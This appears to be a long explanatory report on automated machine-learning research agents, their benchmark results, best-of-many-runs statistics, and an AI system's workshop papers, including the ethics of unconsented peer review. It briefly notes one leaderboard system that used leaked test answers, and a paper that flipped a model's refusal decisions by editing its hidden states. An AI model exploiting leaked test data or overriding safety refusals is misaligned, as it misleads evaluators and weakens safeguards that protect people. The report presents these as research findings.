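AIDE would select a model that scores 0.1% better even if it takes ten hours to train instead of one. In *MARS*, Chen, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) point out that this is usually a bad choice, because the agent could have used the extra nine hours for other experiments. Their agent, also from Google, uses a tree search that calculates each version's reward by multiplying its score by (*t* ÷ *L*)^−0.07, where *t* is the running time and *L* is the time limit. If two versions have the same score but one takes an hour and the other takes four, the faster one gets a reward about 10% higher.

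This penalty is mild. A stronger one did harm because it steered the agent toward trivial models that ran quickly. With the mild penalty, 19.5% of the solutions MARS tried beat its previous best, compared with 16.1% without it.

After each experiment, MARS also compares the new code with the best earlier version and stores a lesson in memory about which difference seems to have changed the score. Of the lessons it later applied, 63% came from a different branch of the search tree. A language model checked all 3,611 lessons and judged that 88% identified the right cause. The researchers checked only 20 by hand and found 18 correct. When they removed the memory entirely, performance fell sharply.

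The other main change was to divide the code into separate files for tasks such as loading data and training, so the agent could repair one part without rewriting the rest. On the 22 lite competitions, the best solutions grew from about 475 lines in one file to about 1,100 lines in six or seven files.

Across all 75 competitions, MARS won medals in 56.0% of attempts. With the same language model and hardware, AIDE won medals in 32.4% and Toledo and colleagues' agent in 37.8%. MARS+, a larger version that runs two searches at once on more powerful hardware, reached 62.7%.

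An agent could also carry lessons from one project to the next. *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) describes HASTE, an agent that collects skills as it works through competitions. It won medals in 40.9% of the lite competitions when it started with no skills, and in 77.3% over a longer campaign in which it accumulated them. The campaign had several phases, so extra attempts may explain some of the difference. If the effect is real, a supplier with many customers would have an advantage over a bank working alone, although a bank might object if lessons from its projects reached a competitor.

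### AIRA2: more experiments and a reliable score

AIRA2, built later at Meta by some of the 2025 study's researchers, runs an evolutionary search on eight GPUs. Each GPU starts a new experiment as soon as it finishes the last one. AIRA2 also replaces the earlier operators, which each produced a single reply from the language model, with small agents that can run code, look at the result and correct their work before submitting a solution.

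*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) also changed how the agent receives its score. In earlier systems the agent split the data and calculated the validation score itself, so a programming mistake could produce a perfect score and lead the search to build on a worthless model. In AIRA2 the agent trains models on 80% of the labelled data, and a separate program scores them on two hidden sets of 10% each, one to guide the search and the other to choose the final model. Every version is scored on the same split, so none can win because its validation data was easier.

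The researchers measured success by *percentile rank*, the share of human competitors that the agent would have beaten. Coming 101st out of 1,001 gives a rank of 90%. This is often more informative than a medal count. *MLE-World* (2026) cites a competition to identify cacti in aerial photographs, in which 150 teams had perfect scores. An agent that scored 0.99996 would have ranked at the 87.7th percentile and won no medal.

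AIRA2's mean percentile rank on 30 of the 75 competitions was 71.8% after 24 hours and 76.0% after 72 hours. The researchers then removed one part of AIRA2 at a time. The language model is Gemini 3.0 Pro in every row of the table except the last.

| Version of AIRA2 | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 71.8% | 76.0% |
| One GPU instead of eight | 56.8% | 63.5% |
| Agent calculates its own score | 56.8% | 56.3% |
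| No evolution, each attempt starts afresh | 64.0% | 65.2% |
| Operators that give a single reply | 68.6% | 73.7% |
| Complete system with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.5% | 83.1% |

The reliable score made the biggest difference over three days. Without it, the extra 48 hours brought no improvement. The self-correcting operators added about three points after 24 hours, which is within the margin of error. They helped most in the first few hours. Switching to a newer language model added almost ten points at 24 hours, more than either evolution or the self-correcting operators.

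In one competition, to predict magnetic interactions between atoms, AIRA2 had a neural network that worked well and tried training it to predict a related chemical property at the same time. The score got worse. Greedy search would have dropped the idea, but the agent noticed from the log that training had stopped after 15 minutes, although it had nine hours available and the model was still improving. It concluded that the model needed more training, trained a larger one for longer, and reached bronze. It then borrowed a data preparation method from a much weaker solution, and later versions reached silver and gold.

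The bank's agent could make the mistake that AIRA2 avoided here. A larger fraud model might perform worse than the baseline only because the agent trained both for the same amount of time.

### The best results now

The table shows how medal rates on all 75 competitions have risen since 2024. The systems ran on different hardware, so small differences in their medal rates mean little.

| Agent | Language model | Time limit | Medal rate |
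|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE (2024) | o1-preview | 24 hours | 17.1% |
| AIRA-dojo (2025) | o3 | 24 hours | 31.6% |
| MARS | Gemini 3 Pro | 24 hours | 56.0% |
| MARS+ | Gemini 3 Pro | 24 hours | 62.7% |
| Iris | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 64.9% |
| ScienceFlow | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 24 hours | 70.2% |
| AIBuildAI-2 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 hours | 70.7% |
| Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro | 24 hours | 70.7% |
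| Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro | 48 hours | 76.0% |

AIRA-dojo is Toledo and colleagues' agent. AIRA2 is missing because its researchers tested it on only 30 competitions. The public leaderboard for OpenAI's *MLE-bench* also lists a system called Disarray at 77.8%, but its developers noted that it used test answers that had leaked into some competitions' data.

Pro² Agent won 57 medals out of 75 (76.0%) in a single run with twice the usual time. Its distinctive feature is a list of problems that might be holding the model back, with possible remedies and a confidence between 0 and 1 for each. To choose the next experiment, it calculates each remedy's priority by dividing its confidence by one plus the number of times it has already worked on that problem. For example, if a remedy for the rarity of fraud has a confidence of 0.6 but the agent has already worked on that problem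 twice, the priority is 0.2. A remedy for late fraud reports with a confidence of 0.3 and no earlier attempts has a priority of 0.3, so it goes first. The agent then raises or lowers its confidence based on each result.

*Beyond Solution-Centric Search* (2026) describes Iris, which also revises its understanding of a problem as results arrive. An earlier version of AIBuildAI, using the same language model, won medals in 63.1% of attempts and gold in 25.8%. Iris's medal rate was less than two percentage points higher, but it needed half the time and won gold in 39.1% of attempts.

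Much of the success comes early. *ScienceFlow* (2026) reports that at least one of three runs won a medal in 54 of the 75 competitions, and that in 35 of those 54, a run won a medal within four hours. A company that pays for computing by the hour may do better to stop after four hours and move on to another problem.

### Does the design of the agent matter?

The rise from 17% to over 70% coincided with two years of rapid progress in language models, so it isn't clear how much of the rise came from better agents. Brilliantov and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by comparing agents with the same language model, hardware and amount of time. They concluded that most of the elaborate machinery around the model no longer helps.

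The biggest gain came from letting the model open files and run commands itself, instead of answering in a chat while another program ran its code. Once the model could do this, the choice of search policy hardly mattered. The largest difference between any two policies was 2.7 percentile points, which was not statistically significant.

They then built a very simple agent called Malena. It works in one long session, with a few tools and an occasional reminder to continue, and decides what to try. On 30 competitions with the language model GLM 5.2, it won medals in 62.5% of attempts, compared with 47.1% for the best of the published systems they tested. One of those systems had a higher average than Malena only with a small model, Gemma 4 31B. This makes sense because a weaker model is more likely to need a program that controls when it debugs and when it starts again.

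Brilliantov and colleagues acknowledge that they may have tuned their own agent, which they knew best, better than its rivals. They also didn't test Pro² Agent, whose developers found that an agent's design still matters. With the same language models, Pro² Agent's first complete solution won a medal in 57.6% of attempts on the lite competitions, compared with 28.8% for an agent that looked up methods without first diagnosing the problem and 12.1% for one that went straight to coding. These figures cover only the start of the search, however, and a plain agent may catch up over 24 hours. Gemini 3.5 Flash also did most of the coding, and as a relatively light model it may benefit more from guidance.

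AIRA2's results are easier to reconcile with Malena's. In AIRA2, evolution helped when eight GPUs were producing solutions that could build on one another, while Malena worked alone and could remember most of what it had tried. AIRA2's reliable score is also a different kind of improvement from a search policy, because it doesn't guide the agent's choices and even an excellent agent would need it.

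If Brilliantov and colleagues are broadly right, a bank with good engineers could rent a leading language model, give it a copy of the fraud code and a trustworthy score, and get much of the benefit without a specialist supplier. Autoscience would then need another advantage, perhaps from the models it seems to be training for itself, or from connecting agents to a customer's data and live systems, which MLE-bench doesn't test.

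## What is gained by running a hundred agents on one problem?

Cowan told Buntz in March 2026 that Autoscience had found it "incredibly useful to have 100 of these systems independently working towards the same goal" and to take the best result. He didn't say how much better that result was than a single run's, or how the company chooses it. The second omission matters more, because the selection method affects how good the chosen result really is.

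### Why the best of many runs is better

Two runs of the same agent on the same problem can produce very different results, because a language model's output is partly random and an early choice can shape the rest of the run. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) ran one agent eight times on a programming contest problem. The final scores ranged from 68.3 to 100.0, so a customer who paid for only one run could have received the lowest-scoring solution. Each run mostly kept refining the kind of solution it had started with, and a lot of extra computing didn't close the gaps between scores.

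The best run's gain depends on how widely the runs vary. Suppose the runs' gains follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. The expected gain of the best of *N* runs is then *μ* + *σ* × *a*(*N*), where *a*(*N*) is the expected maximum of *N* draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

There is no simple exact formula for *a*(*N*), but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists its values up to *N* = 200. For larger *N*, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the approximation (0.2069 × ln(ln *N*) + 0.942)⁴.

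The table applies this to the bank, assuming that the average run gains nothing and that the standard deviation is 0.5 points of fraud caught. Each run lasts 24 hours and is assumed to cost about $22 per hour, which is what an Anthropic experiment spent per agent on computing and language model use (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*).

| Runs | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Expected gain for the bank | Cost |
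|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | $528 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 points | $5,280 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 points | $52,800 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 points | $528,000 |

Each extra point costs roughly $100,000 when going from 10 runs to 100, and about $1.3 million when going from 100 to 1,000. A large bank might still pay for the increase to 100 runs.

Real agents follow this pattern fairly well. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, ran about 100 independent agents on each of 12 tasks. Depending on the task, 20 agents achieved 60% to 94% of the improvement that 100 achieved, and the formula predicts 74%. But on nine of the tasks, the formula predicted a higher score for the best of 100 than any agent reached, in some cases because scores clustered just below a ceiling.

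Because *σ* multiplies the benefit, a company gains more when its agents try different things. Cowan told Buntz that the agents can test a range of model designs, including unconventional ones. This makes sense when only the best result counts, because an unconventional design that fails is no worse than any other failed run.

However, copies of one language model tend to produce the same ideas when they work separately. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes a test in which six agents worked independently to improve a small language model's training code. Five of them began with the same improvement, halving the batch size, which was also the biggest gain in the autoresearch session described earlier. About a third of the experiments were duplicates.

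Spending the money on one very long run instead seems to be worse. In one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, agents averaged 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after twelve, so two six-hour runs were a better use of the money than one twelve-hour run. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) argues that a search has a most economical length, after which it is better to start again. On one programming problem, the cost of a run rose roughly with the square of the number of calls to the language model.

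### Why the winner disappoints

The bank has only each model's score on September's payments, which is partly luck, whereas the example so far has assumed that it knows exactly how good each model is.

Suppose September contains 2,000 frauds, and a new model and the baseline give different answers on 100 of them. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) points out that only the cases on which two versions disagree affect the comparison. If the models are equally good, each of these 100 frauds is like a coin toss, so the difference between the two models' totals has a standard deviation of about 10 frauds (the square root of 100). Even for a bank with 2,000 frauds to test on, that is measurement noise of 0.5 percentage points.

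Suppose a model's true gain *T* and the noise *E* each have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The measured gain is *M* = *T* + *E*. If *T* and *E* are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add, so *M* has a variance of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71. The best of 100 models therefore appears to gain 2.51 × 0.71, or about 1.8 points.

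To find its true gain, the bank needs the expected value of *T* for a given *M*. For normal distributions around zero, this is *k* × *M*, where

*k* = covariance of *T* and *M* ÷ variance of *M*

The noise is unrelated to the true gain, so the covariance of *T* and *M* is just the variance of *T*. This gives the *shrinkage factor*:

*k* = variance of *T* ÷ (variance of *T* + variance of *E*) = 0.25 ÷ 0.5 = 0.5

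The winner's true gain is therefore about 0.9 points, half the apparent gain, because merit and luck contribute equally to a very high score when they vary equally.

The difference shows up on a fresh test set. If the baseline catches 70% of fraud in both months, the winner seems to catch 71.8% in September but should catch about 70.9% in October, because the luck that helped it win doesn't carry over. October's data is noisy too, so the bank might measure 70.4% or 71.4%, but the error is now equally likely to be in either direction.

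Noise also leads the bank to choose a worse model. With perfect measurement, the best of 100 would truly gain 1.25 points instead of 0.9. In this example, a hundred agents with a noisy score do only as well as 16 with a perfect one.

This changes what the bank should spend money on. If it scored the models on four times as many frauds, the standard deviation of the noise would halve, and the winner's true gain would rise from 0.9 to 1.12 points. Running 1,000 agents instead of 100 would raise the gain to 1.15. The extra data would help almost as much as 900 more agents, and the bank may already have it.

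The example also understates the problem, because each agent tries many versions before submitting one. If 100 agents each score 100 versions on September's payments, the winner comes from 10,000 candidates. If we assume the candidates are independent, which exaggerates the effect, the winner would appear to gain 2.7 points but would truly gain 1.4. Both the true gain and the overstatement are larger than in the example.

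### How large the error is in practice

Hu and Tang tested systems that repeatedly rewrite a language model's instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better. The tasks included classifying questions and solving school mathematics problems. When the system chose between rewrites using 16 questions, the final instructions' score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than their accuracy on new questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

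The error can be much smaller. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) examined automated machine learning on 58 datasets and compared the best test score among the candidates with the test score of the candidate one would have picked using the validation data. The average difference was 0.11 points of accuracy with two candidates and 0.27 with 80. A bank with plenty of data would probably have an error closer to these figures than to Hu and Tang's.

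In Toledo and colleagues' study of agents on MLE-bench lite, the validation scores of AIDE, an existing agent, kept improving over 24 hours while its test scores levelled off and even fell slightly. The agents had found better models than the ones they picked. Choosing the final model by its test score instead of its validation score would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points for all the agents examined. For the tree and evolutionary searches, this would have closed the whole gap to an agent that used test scores throughout.

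But no real agent could gain all of those 9 to 13 points. The researchers chose the model with the best test score and then judged it by that same score. Even if every candidate were equally good, one would score highest by chance, so part of the gap is luck that no selection method could capture.

The same caution applies to their suggested remedy. Performance rose by about 10% when the agent could submit the three models with the best validation scores and count only the best test result. A bank could likewise test three finalists on October's payments, but it would then be using those results to choose the winner, so it would need November's payments for an unbiased final figure.

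AIRA2 largely avoids this problem by scoring every model on two hidden sets of data. When Hambardzumyan and colleagues compared it with an ideal agent that chose models by test score, AIRA2 trailed by only about four points of percentile rank.

AIRA2 performed about equally well whether it chose its final model using the data that had guided the search or data kept aside. The researchers concluded that earlier agents' problems came mainly from inconsistent scoring, such as lucky data splits and bugs that produced perfect scores, and much less from memorising the validation set. The bank should still keep separate data, because scores that are good enough for choosing the right model can still overstate its performance.

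In simulations, *Valuing Winners* (2026) found that using separate data to choose a winner and to measure it brought the average error close to zero. Splitting the data leaves less for each step, and it is usually unnecessary when one candidate is clearly ahead.

A company can also estimate the shrinkage factor and apply it. For example, it can score all 100 models on two separate months. If the months are equally noisy, the correlation between the two sets of scores estimates *k*. Hu and Tang estimated the factor from the record of which questions each rewrite got right. In their test with 16 questions, the uncorrected estimate overstated the winners' average advantage by 5.0 points, and the corrected estimate was within 0.6 points of the truth.

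Choices are harder to improve than estimates. Hu and Tang also tried stricter rules for accepting a rewrite, including one that required the winner to succeed again on the other half of the questions. Over whole runs, none of these rules did better than keeping whatever scored higher.

### Should the agents work together?

Independent agents can't learn from one another. If one of Autoscience's hundred agents finds in its first hour that a column of data is unreliable, the other 99 have to find this out for themselves.

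Wang and colleagues compared ways to use 100 agents for the same length of time. The agents worked either alone or in teams with no leader or fixed roles, where any member could post results to a shared forum. Ten teams of ten beat 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and their scores were 27% higher on average.

The task most like the bank's was to build a model that classifies items in a network. The best of 100 single agents scored 81.5, while the best of ten teams of ten scored 95.1. The formula for the best of *N* explains the difference. Single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8, or about 82. Teams averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten should score 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5, or about 92. Dividing the agents into teams left fewer results to choose from, but the average was so much higher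 that the best team still beat the best single agent.

One team of 100 did worse than ten teams of ten on all four tasks where the researchers tried it, and on two of these it did worse than the best of 100 agents working alone. Members of a team copy each other's best solution, which helps a small team but leaves a large one with too few ideas. Teams also did worse than independent agents on three tasks when a manager agent assigned all the work and the others couldn't talk to each other. The evidence on large teams is limited, however, with only one to five runs of each size.

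Cai and colleagues tested a different way to build on good results. Their method runs four agents, picks the best, and replaces all four with copies of it, then repeats this once more. The copies keep the best agent's files but not its conversation history, which makes them less likely to repeat the same reasoning. Across 13 tasks with equal total budgets, the method scored an average of 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.54 for the best of four independent runs and 0.47 for one long run. The independent runs scored lower than the method partly because each had only a quarter of the budget and the work of the other three was not used.

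AIRA2 produced a similar result. When it ran on eight GPUs without building on earlier solutions, its score rose quickly but levelled off at about the score that one GPU eventually reached with evolutionary search. The test put independent agents at a disadvantage, because each agent kept no memory after submitting a solution. Autoscience's agents may keep a memory of their own work throughout a run.

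Sharing findings can slow agents down at first but lead to better results later. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis et al., 2026), agents tried to write the smallest program that recognises handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. Four agents that shared their findings trailed four independent agents for about the first hour, but after 96 hours their program was 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best independent agent and 2,461 for the best known human solution. In a set of puzzle games, five cooperating agents solved as many games as 33 independent ones, but on two of the games a team did worse than a single agent with the same total budget.

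Agents that share findings also need some way to keep trying different ideas. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, nine agents with a shared forum soon concentrated on a few ideas. Giving each agent a different starting direction led to faster improvement and a better final result. In *AReaL-RSI*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) had four agents write fast code for GPUs. When the agents shared findings and had specialised roles, their code ran in 1.9% to 27.5% less time than code from independent agents. Agents that shared findings without specialised roles sometimes did worse than independent ones. Zhou and colleagues didn't hold computing costs equal, though, so some of the advantage may come from extra spending.

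The benefit of teams may shrink as language models improve. Wang and colleagues got their main results with a fairly small model, Qwen3.8-27B. With the stronger DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, teams were clearly ahead on only three of eight tasks, and the network task was a tie. Better models can also make independent runs less useful. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored high but varied little between runs, so extra runs added little.

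Most of these experiments also had scores with almost no noise. A computer can check a proof exactly and measure a program's speed accurately. A fraud score is noisier, so sharing results could spread mistakes. If one agent posts a lucky result from September, its teammates may spend the next day building on it. If the agents worked independently, the mistake would affect only one run. Small teams would limit the damage, as would requiring agents to repeat a result on other data before posting it.

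Cowan described the hundred independent systems in March 2026, before most of these experiments appeared. Autoscience has not said whether its agents now share findings. Cowan's 2025 goal of automated researchers that build on one another's work fits the experiments better.

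## What did the peer-reviewed papers by Carl show?

Autoscience submitted four of Carl's papers to workshops at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the three leading machine learning conferences, and the workshops accepted three. According to Undark, the reviewers did not know that Carl was an AI system. Autoscience announced the acceptances, its first public result, on 3 March 2025 but withdrew the papers. AI News reported that the company wanted to avoid controversy while conferences worked out how to treat research by AI systems.

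In late April, Buntz reported that an ICLR workshop had accepted a full-length paper by an improved version of Carl. ICLR's website lists the abstract, so Autoscience seems to have left this paper in the programme.

### How high was the bar?

It is much easier to get a paper into an ICLR workshop than into the main conference. In 2025, the main conference accepted 32% of submissions and one of its workshops accepted 70%, according to *AI Scientist Passes Workshop Review*, an article on HealthManagement.org. The workshops Autoscience submitted to may have had different rates, but 70% is a reasonable guide.

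Carl's first papers were also short. AI News placed them in ICLR's "Tiny Papers" track, but according to Re-Align's *ICLR 2025 Workshop on Representational Alignment* (2025), the conference had just ended that separate track and now required every workshop to take short papers, "with an eye toward inclusion". Re-Align allowed up to five pages for a short paper and ten for a long one, not counting references.

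Another workshop's instructions to reviewers, published as *Tiny Papers Track*, were to consider whether a paper was clear, whether its findings justified its conclusions, and whether a reader could reproduce the work from the description. Reviewers can answer these questions without running any code, and Cowan told Buntz that human reviewers often lack the time to reproduce results. Acceptance therefore shows that a paper looked sound to its reviewers, but it is weaker evidence that the paper's numbers are right.

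The reviewers of Carl's short papers may not have been enthusiastic. *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), a post by Sakana AI, a Tokyo company with a rival system, discusses "another group" whose description matches Autoscience. Citing that group's own technical report, Sakana says that reviewers on average recommended rejection, and that the papers were accepted because the track aims to be inclusive. Sakana has an interest in making this point, and the average may include the paper that was rejected, which would lower it. But if the figure is even roughly right, the three acceptances owe a good deal to the track's inclusiveness.

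### The experiment on refusals

The full-length paper, *Investigating Alignment Signals in Initial Token Representations*, describes Carl's experiment on how early in a language model's answer one can tell that it will refuse a request. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions to make a weapon.

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it calculates a long list of numbers, called a *hidden state*, which it uses to predict the next token. Carl's experiment used the hidden state at the first token of the answer, when the model has processed the whole request but has written almost nothing.

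The experiment fed this list of numbers into a *probe*, a small separate model that predicts something from a larger model's hidden states. The probe was a logistic regression, one of the simplest models there is. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results:

*s* = *b* + *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + …

Here *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on are the numbers in the hidden state, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. A second formula turns the total into a probability:

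probability of refusal = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*s*))

A total of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a total of 2 gives 88%. The probe predicts a refusal if the probability is above 50%. It was right on 93.1% of the requests kept out of training.

Carl's experiment also changed the hidden state directly, because accurately predicting a refusal from the hidden state doesn't establish that the hidden state causes it. These changes could flip the model's decision, which suggests that the model uses the information the probe picks up. The abstract doesn't include how often the decision flipped or whether random changes of the same size flipped it too, and both are needed to judge the result.

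### What does 93.1% mean?

The probe's 93.1% accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the test requests the model refused. Suppose the model refused 900 of 1,000 requests. A probe that correctly predicted 891 of the refusals but only 40 of the 100 answers would be 93.1% accurate, while a program that always predicted "refusal" would score 90%. If the model had refused half of the requests, 93.1% would be a strong result.

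One remedy is *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracy on refusals and the accuracy on answers. In the example, it would be 69.5%, the average of 99% and 40%. Always guessing "refusal" would score 50%.

The probe also needs to be compared with a baseline that uses only the request's text. Requests that mention bombs or stolen passwords often lead to refusals, so a simple word filter could predict many of them. If the filter scored 92%, the hidden state would add almost nothing. This comparison matters particularly for Carl's paper because its research question, according to the abstract, is whether refusals come from surface cues or from something deeper.

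*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) later made the comparison in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. It trained the same kind of probe on the first token of the reasoning. Balanced accuracy ranged from 76.3% to 87.8%, while controls that used only text predicted far less well. These figures aren't directly comparable with Carl's 93.1%, because they use a different measure and a model that reasons first has more opportunity to change course before it answers. But they make it likely that Carl's main finding is broadly right.

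The 2026 study also found that the signal rises sharply as the model finishes processing the prompt, before it writes anything. If this also happens in ordinary models, the first token of the answer is only an early place to look for a decision that the model has largely made already.

### Was the finding new?

Researchers were already studying how models represent refusal when Carl's paper appeared. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), a digest of research from February 2025, includes a finding that refusals depend on several directions in a model's internal representations rather than one. The programme of another 2025 workshop, ICLR's *Building Trust in LLMs and LLM Applications*, lists a paper on how one kind of safety training changes how models represent refusal.

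Carl's contribution seems to have been narrower. It applied a simple probe at the first token of the answer and then tested the result by intervention. According to Buntz, the idea grew out of one of Carl's earlier workshop submissions. A contribution of this size is normal for a workshop paper.

The experiment was also well suited to an agent. The language model already exists, and fitting a logistic regression to its hidden states takes little computing, so an agent can run many versions in a day. Unlike a change to the bank's fraud model, the paper didn't have to improve on an existing model. An accurate description of how the fraud model works would not catch any more fraud.

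Neither the full text nor the reviews of this paper appear to be public, so outsiders can't check which language models it covered, what share of requests they refused, or what the reviewers thought of the controls. Autoscience was more open about its first papers. Sakana's post refers to reviews that Autoscience published for two of them.

### What people did

For Carl's first papers, staff gave stop or continue signals, corrected citations and formatting, copied output between tools and helped with the first paper's text. Before submission, according to AI News, they also reviewed every line of Carl's code, reran the experiments, and checked the papers for originality, plagiarism and citation errors. Researchers from institutions including MIT, Stanford and Berkeley independently checked the research at a hackathon.

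Autoscience reported only minor human edits to the full-length paper's citations and formatting, but it is less clear whether staff still stopped unpromising projects or repeated the checks on the code.

The checks make the results more believable, since someone other than Carl reran the experiments. But the checks also meant that reviewers saw only papers that experts had already inspected and passed. The company hasn't said how many papers Carl wrote to produce the four submissions, or how many failed the checks. Carl sometimes produced more than the company's staff could read, so the four may have been selected from many.

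If Carl had written 20 papers, five of them good, and staff had picked four of those five to submit, a 75% acceptance rate would fairly measure Carl and its editors together but greatly overstate the quality of a typical paper by Carl. A customer would also need to know the cost of the editing, because if an expert has to spend two days checking each result, the checking may cost more than the agent.

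### Was Carl the first?

Autoscience called Carl the first AI system to produce academically peer-reviewed research. Less than two weeks later, Sakana made a similar claim for The AI Scientist-v2, which also forms hypotheses, runs experiments and writes papers. Buntz's *Sakana AI claims first fully AI-generated paper passes peer review* (2025) appeared on 15 March, and two days later R&D World added a note that Autoscience claimed to have reached a similar milestone earlier.

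Sakana had arranged its test with the organisers of an ICLR workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better". Sakana's staff gave the system a broad topic, chose the three papers they thought best and submitted them unedited. The reviewers knew that three of the 43 submissions might come from an AI system, but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, which placed it in about the top 45% of submissions. The other two scored too low for acceptance.

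In the accepted paper, the AI Scientist-v2 tested a training penalty meant to help neural networks combine familiar concepts in new ways. Networks are often bad at this, whereas people who understand "red" and "triangle" can recognise a red triangle even if they have never seen one. The penalty brought no significant improvement in tests on made-up arithmetic expressions. Reviewers complained of vague definitions and contradictory claims.

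| | Carl's first papers | The AI Scientist-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers submitted | 4 | 3 |
| Papers that passed | 3 | 1 |
| Kind of paper | Short workshop papers | Workshop papers |
| Human changes to the text | Citations and formatting; for one paper, also related work and language | None |
| Final decision by organisers | Yes | No, Sakana withdrew the paper first |
| Organisers' agreement beforehand | No | Yes |

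According to Buntz, Autoscience ranked its own result higher, citing Carl's acceptance rate of three in four against the other system's one in three. Seven papers are too few to support this ranking. If the two systems' papers were equally good and four of the seven were accepted, Carl would still have a 37% chance of getting at least three of those acceptances. Carl's rate is also about what ordinary submissions would achieve at a workshop that accepts 70% of papers, where a batch of four has a 65% chance of at least three acceptances.

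The company also noted that Carl's papers had passed *meta-review*, when organisers consider the reviewers' scores and make the final decision. Sakana's paper never reached that stage because the company had agreed in advance to withdraw any successful paper. The difference is real but small. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist*, a later account of the experiment, reports that the organisers confirmed they would probably have accepted Sakana's paper.

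Sakana chose a workshop that welcomes reports of methods that didn't work, whereas Autoscience described its own workshops as standard ones. This is Autoscience's best argument, because most ideas fail and an agent has an easier job if its idea doesn't need to succeed. Sakana replied that it had picked the workshop for its broad range of topics, and that science needs more published failures. Both points are reasonable, but neither makes the task harder. But Autoscience's venue, a track for short papers that aims to be inclusive, isn't demanding either, and Sakana's successful paper had better reviews if Sakana's account of Autoscience's scores is accurate.

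Sakana has the stronger claim to automation. It found that The AI Scientist-v2 had made embarrassing citation errors, such as crediting a well-known type of neural network to a 2016 work by Goodfellow instead of to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, who introduced it in 1997. Autoscience's staff corrected Carl's citations by hand, so reviewers would have seen fewer such mistakes. Sakana also judged its three papers by the main conference's standards and concluded that none met them.

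Autoscience was therefore the first to announce that workshops had accepted papers produced largely by an AI system, and Sakana was the first to announce that an unedited paper had scored above the acceptance threshold. The order matters little, because the two companies were probably waiting for results from the same round of reviews. Re-Align, for example, sent its decisions to authors on 3 March, the day of Autoscience's announcement. Autoscience still described itself as first a year later, and Buntz repeated the claim, attributing it to the company, in his report on the funding round.

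A third company, Intology, also had papers by its system, Zochi, at the ICLR workshops, and claimed that the reviews were unanimously positive. Later in 2025, according to Scientific American, Intology claimed that a paper by Zochi had passed peer review for the main proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, whose annual meeting is a leading conference on language processing. People verified the results before submission and corresponded with the reviewers, so Zochi wasn't fully autonomous either. But a main conference is much harder to get into than a workshop, and Autoscience has not announced a comparable acceptance for Carl.

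All of these results come from language models that are now well out of date. Such systems could do at least this much in early 2025, and an agent built on a current model should do considerably better.

### Did the reviewers agree to this?

An ICLR spokesperson confirmed that Sakana had informed the conference's leaders and obtained the reviewers' consent, and that Autoscience and Intology had not (TechCrunch, *Academics accuse AI startups of co-opting peer review for publicity*, 19 March 2025).

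Peer review depends mostly on volunteers. Prithviraj Ammanabrolu, a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego, objected that companies were using reviewers to evaluate their products although "no one consented to providing this free labor". Ashwinee Panda of the University of Maryland, who was organising an ICLR workshop, had turned Sakana down when it approached the workshop. Panda considered it disrespectful to submit AI-generated papers without giving organisers the chance to refuse. Alexander Doria, co-founder of the AI company Pleias, proposed that a regulated company or public agency should evaluate such papers for a fee and pay the researchers who do it.

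Reviewing Carl's papers took little labour. TechCrunch cites a survey in which 40% of academics said they spend two to four hours reviewing a study. If each of Carl's four papers had three reviewers, the total would be 24 to 48 hours, and probably less because the papers were short.

The objection becomes much stronger if others do the same. NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, received 17,491 submissions in 2024, about 40% more than the year before. If 100,000 automated researchers, fewer than Cowan has in mind, each submitted one paper a year, they would submit almost six times as many papers as NeurIPS received that year. An AI company can produce papers far faster than volunteer reviewers can read them, and it doesn't pay the reviewers.

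Autoscience argued, according to AI News, that legitimate results belong in the public record regardless of who or what produced them, provided they meet the scientific community's standards. Cowan said in his interview with Buntz that peer review builds credibility for automated researchers just as it does for human ones.

This is a good argument for publishing Carl's papers. If a probe can predict refusals, the finding is just as useful when an agent ran the experiment. Hiding an author's identity also has a practical purpose, because reviewers might otherwise mark a paper down just for coming from an AI system.

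However, the argument doesn't address the critics' complaint, which was about how the companies obtained the reviews. Sakana's design let reviewers judge each paper on its merits while still giving them a choice about taking part. Autoscience could have done the same. It might have had to approach several workshops, since at least one organiser refused Sakana, but consent is only meaningful if people can refuse. Withdrawing the papers afterwards kept them out of the proceedings, but the reviewers had already spent time on them.

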